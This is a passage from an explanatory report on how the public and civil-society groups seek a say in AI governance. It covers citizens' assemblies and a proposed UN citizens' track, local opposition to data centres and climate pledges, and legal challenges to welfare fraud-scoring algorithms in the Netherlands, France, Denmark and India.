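| Engaged California | Any resident, then a smaller group that reflects the workforce | How is AI affecting work, and what should the state do? | A promised report to state policymakers |

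The word "assembly" can hide such differences. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents recommendations to the Scottish and British governments from a one-day "stakeholder assembly", where people with an interest in the subject concluded that the general public should have an assembly of its own.

### What to ask an assembly

An assembly is best suited to questions that depend on values and can wait a few months, such as how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to withhold it. An opinion article in the Miami Herald suggests similar questions for Engaged California, such as whether to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining, and whether to tax the AI industry or protect the state's lead in it.

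For technical AI safety researchers, this would mean giving evidence about what a model can do and how often its safeguards fail. Once an authority had adopted a limit, the researchers would test whether a model stayed within it. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes much the same division of labour, with the public defining values and priorities and experts putting them into practice. Rose, who works at IBM, also hopes that public involvement will ease anxiety about AI and increase its adoption, though people who want less AI would not see wider adoption as a benefit.

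Values and expertise are sometimes hard to separate. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any AI system that makes errors more than 15 percent of the time, and some members wanted the limit closer to 5 percent. How much error to tolerate is a value judgement. But a single limit for every system makes little sense, because a missed heart attack does far more harm than a clumsy translation. A technical adviser could have helped the members write separate limits for different uses without telling them how strict to be.

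Assemblies are poorly suited to technical diagnosis, and they meet too slowly to choose the response to an emergency. But an assembly could help set limits on emergency action in advance, such as who may order a company to switch off a model, for how long, and how soon they must explain the decision publicly. Officials could then act quickly within those limits.

Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the officials had kept to those rules. This is again a question about conduct and fairness, and the assembly would have time to answer it.

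### Five designs for a global assembly

The people at risk from a frontier model live in more than one country. In its 2024 paper *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, set out ways to involve the whole world. Davies summarises the paper's five designs in *OpenGovHub discussion*.

1. Deliberative review. Regional panels meet before a summit or a major scientific report, and members of the public then carry the panels' views into the event.
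2. Global assembly. Organisers draw one independent assembly by lottery from across the world, while communities organise their own assemblies alongside it.
3. Distributed dialogue. Partner organisations in many places hold local discussions to a common plan. A global report combines the results, and the partners press for changes at home.
4. Collective intelligence. Large numbers of people take part through digital platforms, and the results go to companies and policymakers.
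5. Commissioning body. A group of experts with a budget pays for existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. A standing climate assembly could, for instance, consider AI's effects on the environment.

A small version of deliberative review has already taken place in Britain. In 2023, a People's Panel on AI followed the government's AI Safety Summit for four days and questioned experts who had been there (Davies, 2026, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

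Of the five designs, only the global assembly is built around a lottery. An assembly of 100 would have one member for about every 80 million people and could not include someone from every country, though quotas could still balance continents, ages and incomes. Digital platforms can reach far more people, but Davies warns against relying on them alone, because AI also affects people who are not online. In a distributed dialogue, local hosts strongly influence who turns up. Under a commissioning body, experts would choose the questions, which is a large part of the power deliberative democrats wanted to take away from them.

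### The citizens' track

In July 2026, Davies and three co-authors proposed a permanent citizens' track that draws on several of these designs, in the white paper *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. The track would run alongside official meetings on AI, in particular the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of international meetings that began that month. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), it needs engagement from the international bodies at the top, community assemblies at the bottom, and "docking points" to connect them.

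A docking point is a place in an official process where the results of public deliberation can enter. Davies's examples are contributions made before a meeting's agenda is settled and slots on the main agenda. On Arnstein's ladder of participation this is still consultation, or at most placation, because officials keep the right to decide. But they would have agreed in advance when to listen, and the organisers would track how the public's contributions shaped the discussion and report back to participants.

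Much of the plan comes from climate politics. Davies and Colom (2025) point out in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* that the UN had already copied its new AI institutions, a scientific panel and a regular meeting, from its climate institutions. At COP30, the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, the hosts launched a citizens' track. *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* traces the idea to a policy paper by the Iswe Foundation and Laurence Tubiana, head of the European Climate Foundation. The first cycle was meant to involve more than 100,000 people in 30 countries, with a goal of one million people by 2028.

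The climate track centres on an assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery, who spent more than 40 hours learning about the issues. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead* describes plans for Brazil to invite a permanent assembly to report back at the next talks in Bonn and at COP31, which would connect the assembly to the formal negotiations. According to Connected by Data's account of a planning workshop, the AI campaigners also looked at how the climate track measures its effects, which include action by institutions and by citizens.

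The campaigners' main evidence that such participation is possible is a case book of more than 80 exercises on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. The exercises averaged roughly 2,500 people each, many times the size of a normal citizens' assembly, so most participants must have taken part in something larger and probably less intensive. The case book shows that people in many countries will take part when asked, but it is weaker evidence for the full assembly model.

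Some people at the planning workshop disliked the word "citizen", which can exclude immigrants and refugees. Others feared that the track would reach only people with time, money and an existing interest, or were sceptical of the UN itself. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes three formats the organisers have in mind, in increasing order of formality: short community conversations, longer community assemblies, and full citizens' assemblies. In September 2026 the organisers were still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the community assemblies, according to the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI.

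### Starting locally instead

Some of the strongest criticism of a global assembly comes from people who support citizens' assemblies. Claudia Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, which promotes them, and Stefaan Verhulst co-founded two research groups on data and governance. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argue in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* that money for a global assembly would do more good in cities and regions. No global public authority can enforce an assembly's recommendations, and global recommendations tend to be vague. An earlier global assembly on climate produced a declaration of seven one-sentence statements, one of which affirms the Paris Agreement, and Verhulst and Chwalisz find it hard to point to any concrete effect.

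Verhulst and Chwalisz see four advantages in working locally. Residents know how an AI system will fit into their hospitals and schools. They can watch a decision being made and influence it, which builds trust. A community that helped write the rules is more likely to consent to a system. A local assembly also has time to weigh the trade-offs with officials who can act on the result. Verhulst and Chwalisz therefore propose local and regional assemblies, training for residents and officials, and local rules for data, as well as assemblies on European Union policy. One database lists 153 examples of AI governance below the national level.

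The dispute is partly about what to fund first. Verhulst and Chwalisz want local work to feed into global governance eventually, and the citizens' track would depend on community assemblies. The Data Tank, which Verhulst co-founded, is among the track's supporters.

Starting locally works well for AI that a local authority buys or controls. Snohomish County can decide whether its staff may use AI to answer emails, but not whether OpenAI releases a model that could attack the county's network. A hundred well-run county assemblies would have no more power over that release than one. One objection to a global assembly is that it has no authority to answer to, and for catastrophic risk this applies to local assemblies too.

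The European Union, where Verhulst and Chwalisz also want assemblies, has power over the companies that build frontier models, and so does California. The Governor of California lists state laws that guide the development of these models and guard against catastrophic harm, and says that 33 of the world's top 50 AI companies are Californian. An assembly there could make recommendations about acceptable risk to legislators who can act on them, but in 2026 the state asked its residents about jobs and the economy instead.

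## What climate and environmental organisations want from AI governance

Most of the work that climate and environmental organisations do on AI concerns the approval of new data centres, the large halls of servers where AI companies train and run their models. The companies need many of these buildings, which use electricity, land and often water, and in most places a public authority has to approve each new one. Unlike a citizens' assembly, which has only as much authority as a government gives it, a county board can already refuse permission for a building.

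Climate and environmental organisations mainly object that data centres harm people who never agreed to them. *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), Local Progress's guide for local elected officials, lists strained water and energy supplies, higher utility bills, pollution, and public budgets drained by tax breaks. Local Progress argues that technology companies count on getting approval before a community has time to assess the risks and promised benefits.

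Data centre permitting is also one of the few points at which the public has a legal say over AI. The public had no vote on the release of GPT-6 Astra, but a company that wants to build a data centre often has to give public notice, attend a hearing and persuade locally elected officials. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for infrastructure. But data centres typically don't need a federal permit (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*), so most of the power stays with states and local governments.

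A planning board has authority over land, water, noise and electricity, but it cannot consider whether a model that will run in a data centre can attack computer networks. Technical AI safety researchers have little to add to a hearing about an aquifer. The interests of environmental organisations and AI safety researchers overlap mainly where fewer data centres would also slow progress in frontier AI.

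### What a large site uses

Developers now plan some AI data centres at one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site of that size running at 80 percent of capacity would use about 7 billion kilowatt-hours (7 terawatt-hours) a year, about as much as 650,000 American homes. Gas power stations emit roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so powering the site with gas would emit about 2.8 million tonnes a year.

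The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. That is double their current consumption and about as much as Japan uses, according to AsiaOne's *Environmental groups embrace AI, even as they warn of data center impacts* (2026), a Reuters report. The agency expects this to produce more than 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. About 135 of the gigawatt sites would use that much electricity. If they all ran on gas, they would emit about 380 million tonnes, so the IEA must expect a mix of power somewhat cleaner than gas. Coal now supplies about 30 percent of data centres' electricity, according to Euronews (2026).

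These totals cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments, but AI is responsible for much of the recent growth. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the hosts of COP31, the 2026 UN climate summit, cites a newer IEA finding that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025.

The IEA also expects data centres' water consumption to grow from about 560 billion litres in 2023 to 1.2 trillion litres a year by 2030. If this water were divided in proportion to electricity use, the gigawatt site's share would be about 9 billion litres a year. A real site could take far more or far less from the local supply, depending mostly on how its operator cools the servers.

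Data centres produce a small share of global emissions. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from energy, so even 300 million tonnes from data centres would be less than 1 percent. This common objection is fair against anyone who treats data centres as the main cause of climate change, but it is a weaker answer to people who live near one, because their town's wells and power lines have to meet the whole site's demand.

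Buying clean power may not reduce total emissions. If a company buys the output of an existing wind farm, the farm's previous customers may have to use gas power instead. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for an internet without fossil fuels, complains that data centres are taking renewable power that other sectors need, and wants them to run only on "new and additional" renewable energy. Amazon told Reuters that its AI products were among the most sustainable, partly because it buys low-carbon electricity. The effect on emissions depends more on whether those purchases led anyone to build more wind and solar power than on how much electricity Amazon bought.

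### Planning objections

In the United States, a developer can build a data centre "by right" where zoning rules already allow one, and officials check only that the plans meet the code. Elsewhere, the developer has to apply for a rezoning or a special permit, which normally means a public notice, a hearing and a vote. Residents' chance to object can therefore depend on rules that officials wrote before anyone proposed a gigawatt site. In September 2026, Prince William County in Virginia moved to end by-right development of data centres (Urbano, 2026, *Data Centers*).

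Residents also need to know what is being proposed. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) passes on advice from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, about recognising a data centre from a vague application, such as one that describes it only as "light industrial". Some developers have required local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that several states have responded by restricting these agreements. A resident who learns a project's size, water use or eventual tenant only on the night of the hearing is on one of the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder of participation.

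### Utility hearings

State commissions regulate the prices that most American electricity companies charge, and often have to approve new power stations or special contracts with very large customers. An organisation can ask to become a party to a commission's case and, if the commission agrees, can request documents, present expert witnesses and cross-examine the utility's. This gives it far more influence than speaking for a few minutes at a public hearing, but it needs lawyers and people who understand electricity pricing, which neighbourhood groups rarely have.

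Much of the argument is about who pays for the grid equipment that data centres need. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on power lines and substations for one data centre. If it recovers the money from a million households over 20 years, each household pays $25 a year, before interest. If the utility commission charges the data centre instead, households pay nothing at first, but they could still have to pay if the owner closes the site after five years and leaves the utility with most of the debt. Campaigners therefore care about the contract's length and the penalty for leaving early, as well as the price.

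The World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, wants companies to pay for their own grid upgrades. Households can support this demand whatever they think of AI, because they could otherwise have to pay for a company's substation.

### Lawsuits and disclosure rules

Courts usually ask whether officials followed the law, and much less often whether a data centre is a good idea. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a huge data centre complex planned beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, because the county had not advertised the public hearing properly. Procedural victories like this can delay a developer for years, but they can also be temporary, since a county may be able to repeat the hearing with correct notice and reach the same decision.

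Counties in Texas have little power to refuse a project outright, so some have turned to rules requiring developers to disclose how much water and energy they will use. In Hood County, where eight proposed projects were in dispute by June 2026, developers responded by suing.

Disclosure rules are the mildest of the organisations' demands and one of the most widely shared. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called on AI companies to disclose their environmental impact and to run their facilities on renewable electricity by 2030. Disclosure rules work only if companies face a penalty for ignoring them. Urbano notes that Texas now penalises data centres that fail to file required water reports. Even then, residents can learn how much water a site has used but gain no power to reduce the amount.

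### Project Blue in Tucson

One dispute in Arizona went through several of these stages. In 2025 the developer Beale Infrastructure wanted to build a data centre complex called Project Blue on 290 acres of county land outside Tucson. Some local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements. Residents learned from a county memo, which reporters obtained, that the expected user was Amazon Web Services. In June the county supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell and rezone the land.

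The developer also needed Tucson to annex the site so that it could use the city's water. Residents filled public meetings to object to the water and electricity the complex would need, and in August the city council voted unanimously against annexation.

Beale then switched to a cooling system that would need much less water and continued the project under the county's approval. In December 2025, the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, approved a contract for Tucson Electric Power to supply the site.

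The campaign had kept the complex off the city's water supply but had not stopped the project. The council could refuse only what it controlled, and the developer had other authorities to go to. The new design may also have increased the complex's electricity use, because cooling with less water often takes more power.

### Moratoria

A moratorium on data centres stops a local or state government from accepting or approving applications for a set time. Officials usually say they need the time to write rules on zoning, water, noise and electricity. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends at least 180 days, so that officials can notify residents and hear from them. Some pauses turn into bans. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet and later permanently banned those larger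 than 12,500. A typical hyperscale data centre, the kind the largest technology companies build, is many times larger than either limit.

By early November 2026, a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states, according to Hunter. Of these, local governments passed 196 in June, July and August, and only 28 in September. The most common length was one year, and governments had extended at least 25 of the moratoria. Several Californian cities and counties began with 45-day emergency measures and later extended them by months or years.

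Many of these places had no data centre proposals of their own. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, which had no proposal, adopted a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply. A pause that long is close to a ban, since writing a zoning code probably wouldn't take five years.

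States have been more hesitant. In July, New York became the first to impose a statewide moratorium, which covers sites of 50 megawatts or more and can last up to a year. *Pausing Progress?*, by ACEC, an association of engineering companies, reports that by the start of that month lawmakers in 15 states had considered bans or moratoria, six of the proposals had failed, and Maine's had been vetoed. Texas, under a Republican governor, paused new connections to its grid and ordered an audit of data centre projects.

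State legislatures have also become less keen to attract data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11 percent of new data centre bills created or increased incentives for development, compared with about 32 percent in an earlier review. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but the drop is too large for a few disputed classifications to explain.

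Voters have gone further than most legislators. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by November 4 voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres during 2026, and 46 went against the industry. They approved 33 of the 34 proposed restrictions and rejected all 13 measures that favoured development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). These results may overstate opposition elsewhere, since the votes took place only where someone had cared enough to put the question on the ballot. But in a Gallup survey in March, 71 percent of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area.

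### How many projects opponents have stopped

The best-known counts of local opposition to data centres come from Data Center Watch, which studies political risks to these projects. Its *Q1 2026* report found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects from January to March, representing about as much investment as the projects blocked or delayed in all of 2025. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that there were 833 opposition groups across 49 states by then. The second-quarter figures appear in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a count by another firm, Relae, that includes only cancelled projects.

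| Period in 2026 | Source of the count | What it includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The third row can't be compared directly with the first two, because a delayed project may still go ahead. Relae's own figure for the same quarter of 2025 was seven, so cancellations have more than doubled. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 cancelled projects and ruled out four more through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The fall between the first and second quarters may mean that opposition weakened, or that developers stopped applying in places where they expected to lose.

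These counts do not measure how much AI computing the opposition has prevented, because a developer who loses in one county can try another. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities and townships, and fewer than 1 percent of them have a moratorium that the Virginia researchers reviewed. Most of the rest lack the power lines or land for a large site, but developers do not need many suitable places.

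Moving a project can also increase its emissions. Suppose a state whose grid emits 0.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour rejects the gigawatt site, and the developer builds it on a coal-heavy grid that emits 0.7. The site's yearly emissions rise from 0.7 million tonnes to 4.9 million. A group that opposes data centres to protect local people may accept this because the first state's residents avoid the noise and the demand on their water, but a climate organisation should not.

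### The call for a wider freeze

Greenpeace International's petition *Break Free from Big Tech* calls on world leaders to halt the construction and approval of "mega data centres" until governments enforce strict standards to protect the climate, water and communities. A halt across a whole continent, or the world, would leave developers fewer places to move to than a local one. Greenpeace also wants governments to require 100 percent new renewable energy. It compares the present to an early chance to avoid dependence on oil, and says that pausing approvals would restore democratic control.

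The petition does not specify how large a "mega" data centre is, how strict the standards must be, or who would decide whether governments were enforcing them. The freeze could therefore last a year or indefinitely. Petitions usually leave out such details, and a short text is easier to sign, but the signatories may want quite different things.

Local groups in many European countries planned protests for November 6 and 7, 2026, under the slogan "stop dirty data centres". Hale (2026), in *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition*, reported on them as they began. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) describes their demand as an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe. Beyond Fossil Fuels campaigns for Europe to run entirely on renewable power by 2035, but data centres that run on gas are a reason to keep gas power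 stations open. It also fears that data centres will take scarce power during a fossil fuel crisis that has already raised the cost of living.

Unlike environmental organisations that want a freeze, the World Resources Institute would let construction continue with clean power, full disclosure and an early role for local communities. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, by Turner Lee and West at the Brookings Institution, makes a similar case from outside the environmental movement for holding the companies accountable. Supporters of a moratorium can answer that companies accept conditions more readily when the alternative is no permit. That argument works only if officials use the pause to write the conditions, and many of the American moratoria are due to expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027.

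### The industry's response

*OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, October 2, 2026) reported the creation of the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose first task is to stop states from blocking AI data centres. Its founders include OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank.

The choice of states makes sense because a state legislature is a single target, and one state law could override dozens of local victories. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, observes that local opponents have a better chance of influencing decisions in cities and counties, and that companies would find it complicated to lobby hundreds of local governments. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard lists state laws that override local preferences among the four main trends in American data centre policy, alongside moratoria.

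The industry also has the federal government's support. Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to speed up reviews of large data centres, and in August 2026 said that communities opposing them would "end up being backwards and poor". A town that refuses a data centre gives up tax revenue and some jobs, though how much depends partly on the tax breaks it would have offered. Local Progress argues that the promised economic benefits rarely appear.

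### The Antalya pledge

The organisations took the dispute to COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. Türkiye released the text of an AI pledge in October and formally launched it on November 16 with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. Governments, companies, research institutions and civil society organisations can sign it. Signatories agree to power AI sustainably, manage it responsibly over its whole life, support reporting of its environmental impact, and finance its use for climate action, particularly in developing countries.

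The pledge is voluntary, and its aims "create no new obligations". An annex lists further commitments for governments to tick. A government that ticks the first says it is interested in "progressively" asking AI providers to disclose their energy use and environmental impact, but does not promise to require disclosure, set a date or penalise a company that refuses.

According to ITU (2026), yearly reviews at the climate summits until 2030 will ensure accountability. World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) welcomes the pledge's direction but finds no mechanism in it for holding anyone to account. The institute also objects that signatories do not commit to involving communities in decisions about data centres or to protecting their water and air. Brazil had already set an example of public involvement by launching a citizens' track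 at the previous summit.

Beyond Fossil Fuels was harsher, warning that the pledge could give large technology companies a green seal of approval without adequate safeguards on their energy use or dependence on fossil fuels, according to Haberler's *Beyond Fossil Fuels, Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'nde yeterli güvence görmüyor* (2026). Beyond Fossil Fuels' *COP31* (2026) recounts that the summit's hosts failed to get all countries to agree on an overall decision because some objected that the draft left out fossil fuels.

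The pledge helps civil society organisations because a government that has agreed to disclosure will find it harder to argue at home that disclosure is unreasonable. Organisations can also ask the government at COP32 what it has done, but the pledge gives them no way to make it answer.

### Using AI to protect the environment

The pledge's signatories also declare that AI can be part of the solution to climate change. In 2025 the IEA estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5 percent of the energy sector's total, which is several times what data centres emit. The agency cautioned that such adoption was far from assured.

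The signatories of a civil society statement published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German foundation linked to the Green party, say that AI is "not a techno-solution" to the climate crisis and that summit policy should rest on independent evidence, not companies' marketing. They are right to ask for evidence, but the claim that AI raises emissions overall needs evidence too. Nobody can calculate the net effect yet, because data centres already produce emissions while the savings have yet to happen.

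The total may also be the wrong thing to argue about, because the same building can run software that helps a grid use more wind power and software that generates videos, and only the first is likely to reduce emissions. A planning board told about AI's climate benefits could reasonably ask what share of the site would go to such work. The developer may not know, because tenants can change what they run.

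Environmental organisations use AI themselves. All 15 major environmental, conservation and development organisations that Reuters asked said they used AI and worried about the data centres behind it. Conservation International uses AI to assess possible wildfires that satellites detect in Cambodia and to alert forest patrols. In Kenya, nine people at Save the Elephants spent nine months reviewing about 200,000 photographs from an aerial survey. AI can now do a similar analysis in hours, and it showed that human counters had been missing about a third of the elephants and three-quarters of the oryx.

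Critics can fairly call it inconsistent to demand a halt to data centres while depending on them. The charge is strongest against anyone who says AI has no environmental value, and weaker against those who want a freeze on new mega data centres, which would leave existing ones running. Save the Elephants' models can run on Nvidia's GeForce graphics platform, best known for video games, so its elephant counting is poor evidence that gigawatt sites are needed. Other projects rely more on the big companies. The Jane Goodall Institute expects a tool it built with Amazon Web Services to cut the time needed to digitise decades of chimpanzee records from at least 13 years to about two.

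The World Resources Institute limits its own use of AI to generate images and videos, which takes a lot of computing. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but to compare the emissions from its AI use with the benefits, an organisation would need energy figures for the particular models and services it uses. Mandatory disclosure by AI companies, which the institute wants, could provide those figures.

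## What anti-poverty and development organisations want from AI governance

Anti-poverty and development organisations work with people who often first encounter AI when a government office uses it to check on them. A tenant who claims housing benefit cannot opt out of the software that picks claimants for investigation, and may not know that it exists. These organisations argue that poor people gain least from AI, because the profits go to shareholders and the services work best for people who have good phones and reliable electricity and speak a widely spoken language. Poor people and poor countries also have little say in how companies build AI or how governments regulate it.

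Anti-poverty and development organisations want protection from automated decisions, a fairer share of what AI produces, and a voice for poorer countries when governments write international rules. They have had fewer formal chances to influence decisions than opponents of data centres, because a benefits agency can usually start scoring claimants without the public hearing that a developer often needs before building. Campaigners have had to rely on lawsuits, requests for official documents and publicity.

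### The people a fraud detector flags

In an invented example, a benefits agency pays a million claimants, 1 percent of whom are cheating. Its software flags 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All claimants | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

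If one claimant in 100 is cheating and the software classifies 95 percent of all claimants correctly, about 85 percent of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Honest claimants are so numerous that even a low error rate among them produces many false flags. The agency could still truthfully advertise the 95 percent figure. If 10 percent of claimants were cheating, about two-thirds of the people the same software flagged would be guilty.

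The agency has a reasonable defence. With the software, it finds about 15 cheats in every 100 investigations, compared with one if it chose claimants at random. It has to choose somehow, and caseworkers' hunches can be prejudiced too.

The harm a false flag does to a claimant depends on what the agency does next. If a caseworker compares the claim with tax records and closes the file, the claimant may never notice. If the agency suspends payments of £100 a week for six weeks while it investigates, it withholds nearly £30 million from honest people, many of whom have no savings. Some will fall behind on their rent, and if they lose their tenancy, back payments months later will not restore it. Others may stop claiming money they are entitled to.

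Human review helps less than people might expect. Suppose caseworkers check every flag, confirm all 9,000 real cases and wrongly uphold one in ten of the other flags. The agency would then penalise 13,950 people, more than a third of them innocent. Caseworkers may be more likely to make this mistake if they see a high risk score before they open the file.

The errors are also unlikely to be evenly spread. The 5 percent rate of false flags could be an average of 3 percent for four-fifths of honest claimants and 13 percent for the other fifth, perhaps people in poor districts whose working hours change every month. That fifth would receive 52 percent of the false flags. The software would probably flag many of the same people again the next year, because their circumstances would not have changed.

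The agency could flag only people with higher scores. If this cut the share of honest claimants wrongly flagged to 0.5 percent and the share of cheats caught to 60 percent, the software would wrongly flag 4,950 people and miss 4,000 cheats. Statisticians can calculate these numbers, but they have no special authority to decide whether sparing 44,550 honest people an investigation is worth missing another 3,000 cheats.

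Technical AI safety researchers could measure such error rates and compare them between groups. But much of their work aims to make AI systems behave as intended, and this detector may be doing what the agency intended. Anti-poverty organisations are more likely to object to the choice of who bears the detector's mistakes.

### The Dutch and French lawsuits

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined tax, employment, benefits, housing, debt and other records. A secret risk model then picked out people for investigation. Authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, most of them poor. Privacy groups, human rights lawyers, two well-known writers and the country's largest trade union federation sued the state, with support from Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty.

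In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that a state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that outsiders could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and that the authorities had no duty to tell people when the system flagged them. The government did not appeal.

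The judgment ended SyRI but did not prohibit risk scoring, and the court might have upheld a more transparent system. It also did not help the victims of a separate scandal at the Dutch tax authority, which had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the authority's risk model had treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

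In France, the national family benefits agency, CNAF, gives claimants a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely their files are to contain overpayments, and uses the scores to choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code of earlier versions of the scoring system and found that a low income, unemployment and living in a disadvantaged area all raised a person's score. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty's French branch and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. The coalition included groups that worked directly with people CNAF scores, among them a housing charity and a movement of unemployed people.

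CNAF has maintained that its model is designed to detect payment errors, not particular kinds of people. That may well be true, since people with irregular work must report income changes more often than people with steady salaries and so have more chances to make a mistake. If so, complicated benefit rules cause many of the errors, and the agency is investigating poor households because their benefits are complicated. Simpler rules might prevent more overpayments than better software would detect.

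In such cases, it can be legally difficult to determine when a decision counts as automated. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it seriously affects them. An agency can answer that its software only selects files and an official decides. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. An agency whose officials nearly always follow the score is therefore in a weaker position than one whose officials often overrule it.

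### Amnesty's investigations

Amnesty has also examined welfare systems on which no court had ruled. In 2024 it reported that Denmark's benefits authority used up to 60 algorithms to select people for fraud investigations. One was designed to detect unusual living patterns among claimants who said they were single, and some used data on ties to foreign countries. Amnesty argued that the Danish system might amount to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act prohibits, but the authorities rejected this. That year Amnesty also called on Sweden's social insurance agency to stop using a system that, according to a journalistic investigation, disproportionately flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds.

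The Danish authorities gave Amnesty partly redacted documents but refused full access to the code and data. Amnesty therefore has stronger evidence about what information the models use than about how often they are wrong. An agency that withholds its error rates can say that critics have not proved their case, which is a good reason to make publishing those rates compulsory.

Similar problems arise in poorer countries. Officials in the Indian state of Telangana used software called Samagra Vedika, which Amnesty has also studied, to combine government records and identify families too well off for subsidised food. In one case Al Jazeera reported in 2024, the system confused a rickshaw puller with a car owner of a similar name, and the household lost its ration card. After India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck cancelled cards, officials found that at least 7.5 percent of the cancellations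 they rechecked were wrong. A right to appeal would have been of limited use to a family that did not know why its card had stopped working. To challenge the cancellation, the family would have needed to see the record wrongly matched to it, and to have food in the meantime.

### Oxfam on profits and extreme risks

Oxfam, an international group of charities, approaches AI mainly as an issue of wealth inequality. In Oxfam America's *What Nvidia's $235 billion stock buybacks program says about inequality*, the researcher Maria Atuesta warns that the chipmaker's plan could worsen an unequal economic system. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, which gives each remaining share a larger claim on future profits. This benefits shareholders, and the richest tenth of American households own close to 90 percent of household-held shares.

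*Small AI, Big Impact* (World Bank, 2026) reports that 2.2 billion people are still offline, and $235 billion is about $107 for each of them. But cancelling the buyback would leave the money with Nvidia. Sharing the gains more fairly would take a further step, such as a tax on profits, better wages for the workers who prepare training data, or cheap access to the technology. The revenue from an American tax on AI profits would go first to the US Treasury, and perhaps little of it would reach poor people in other countries.

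Oxfam America has also taken up dangers that more often concern AI safety organisations. Its *Anthropic IPO Raises Concerns Around Extreme AI Risks* analysed the company as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and also raised concerns about corporate oversight. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing for the sale ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The shares began trading on November 19. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

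Anti-poverty organisations have good reason to care about extreme risks, because the poorest people would have the least to fall back on in a disaster. A week without electronic payments might leave a family that lives on each day's earnings hungry, while a family with savings would only be inconvenienced.

A share sale also gives campaigners a new way to apply pressure, since shareholders can question directors at annual meetings and sometimes put proposals to a vote. Oxfam America has used this method, for instance, to press vaccine makers to share their technology during the Covid-19 pandemic. But voting power depends on the number of shares owned, so a charity with a small holding can embarrass a board but will rarely outvote it, and most of the people Oxfam helps own no shares.

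### Small charities that use AI and have no say in it

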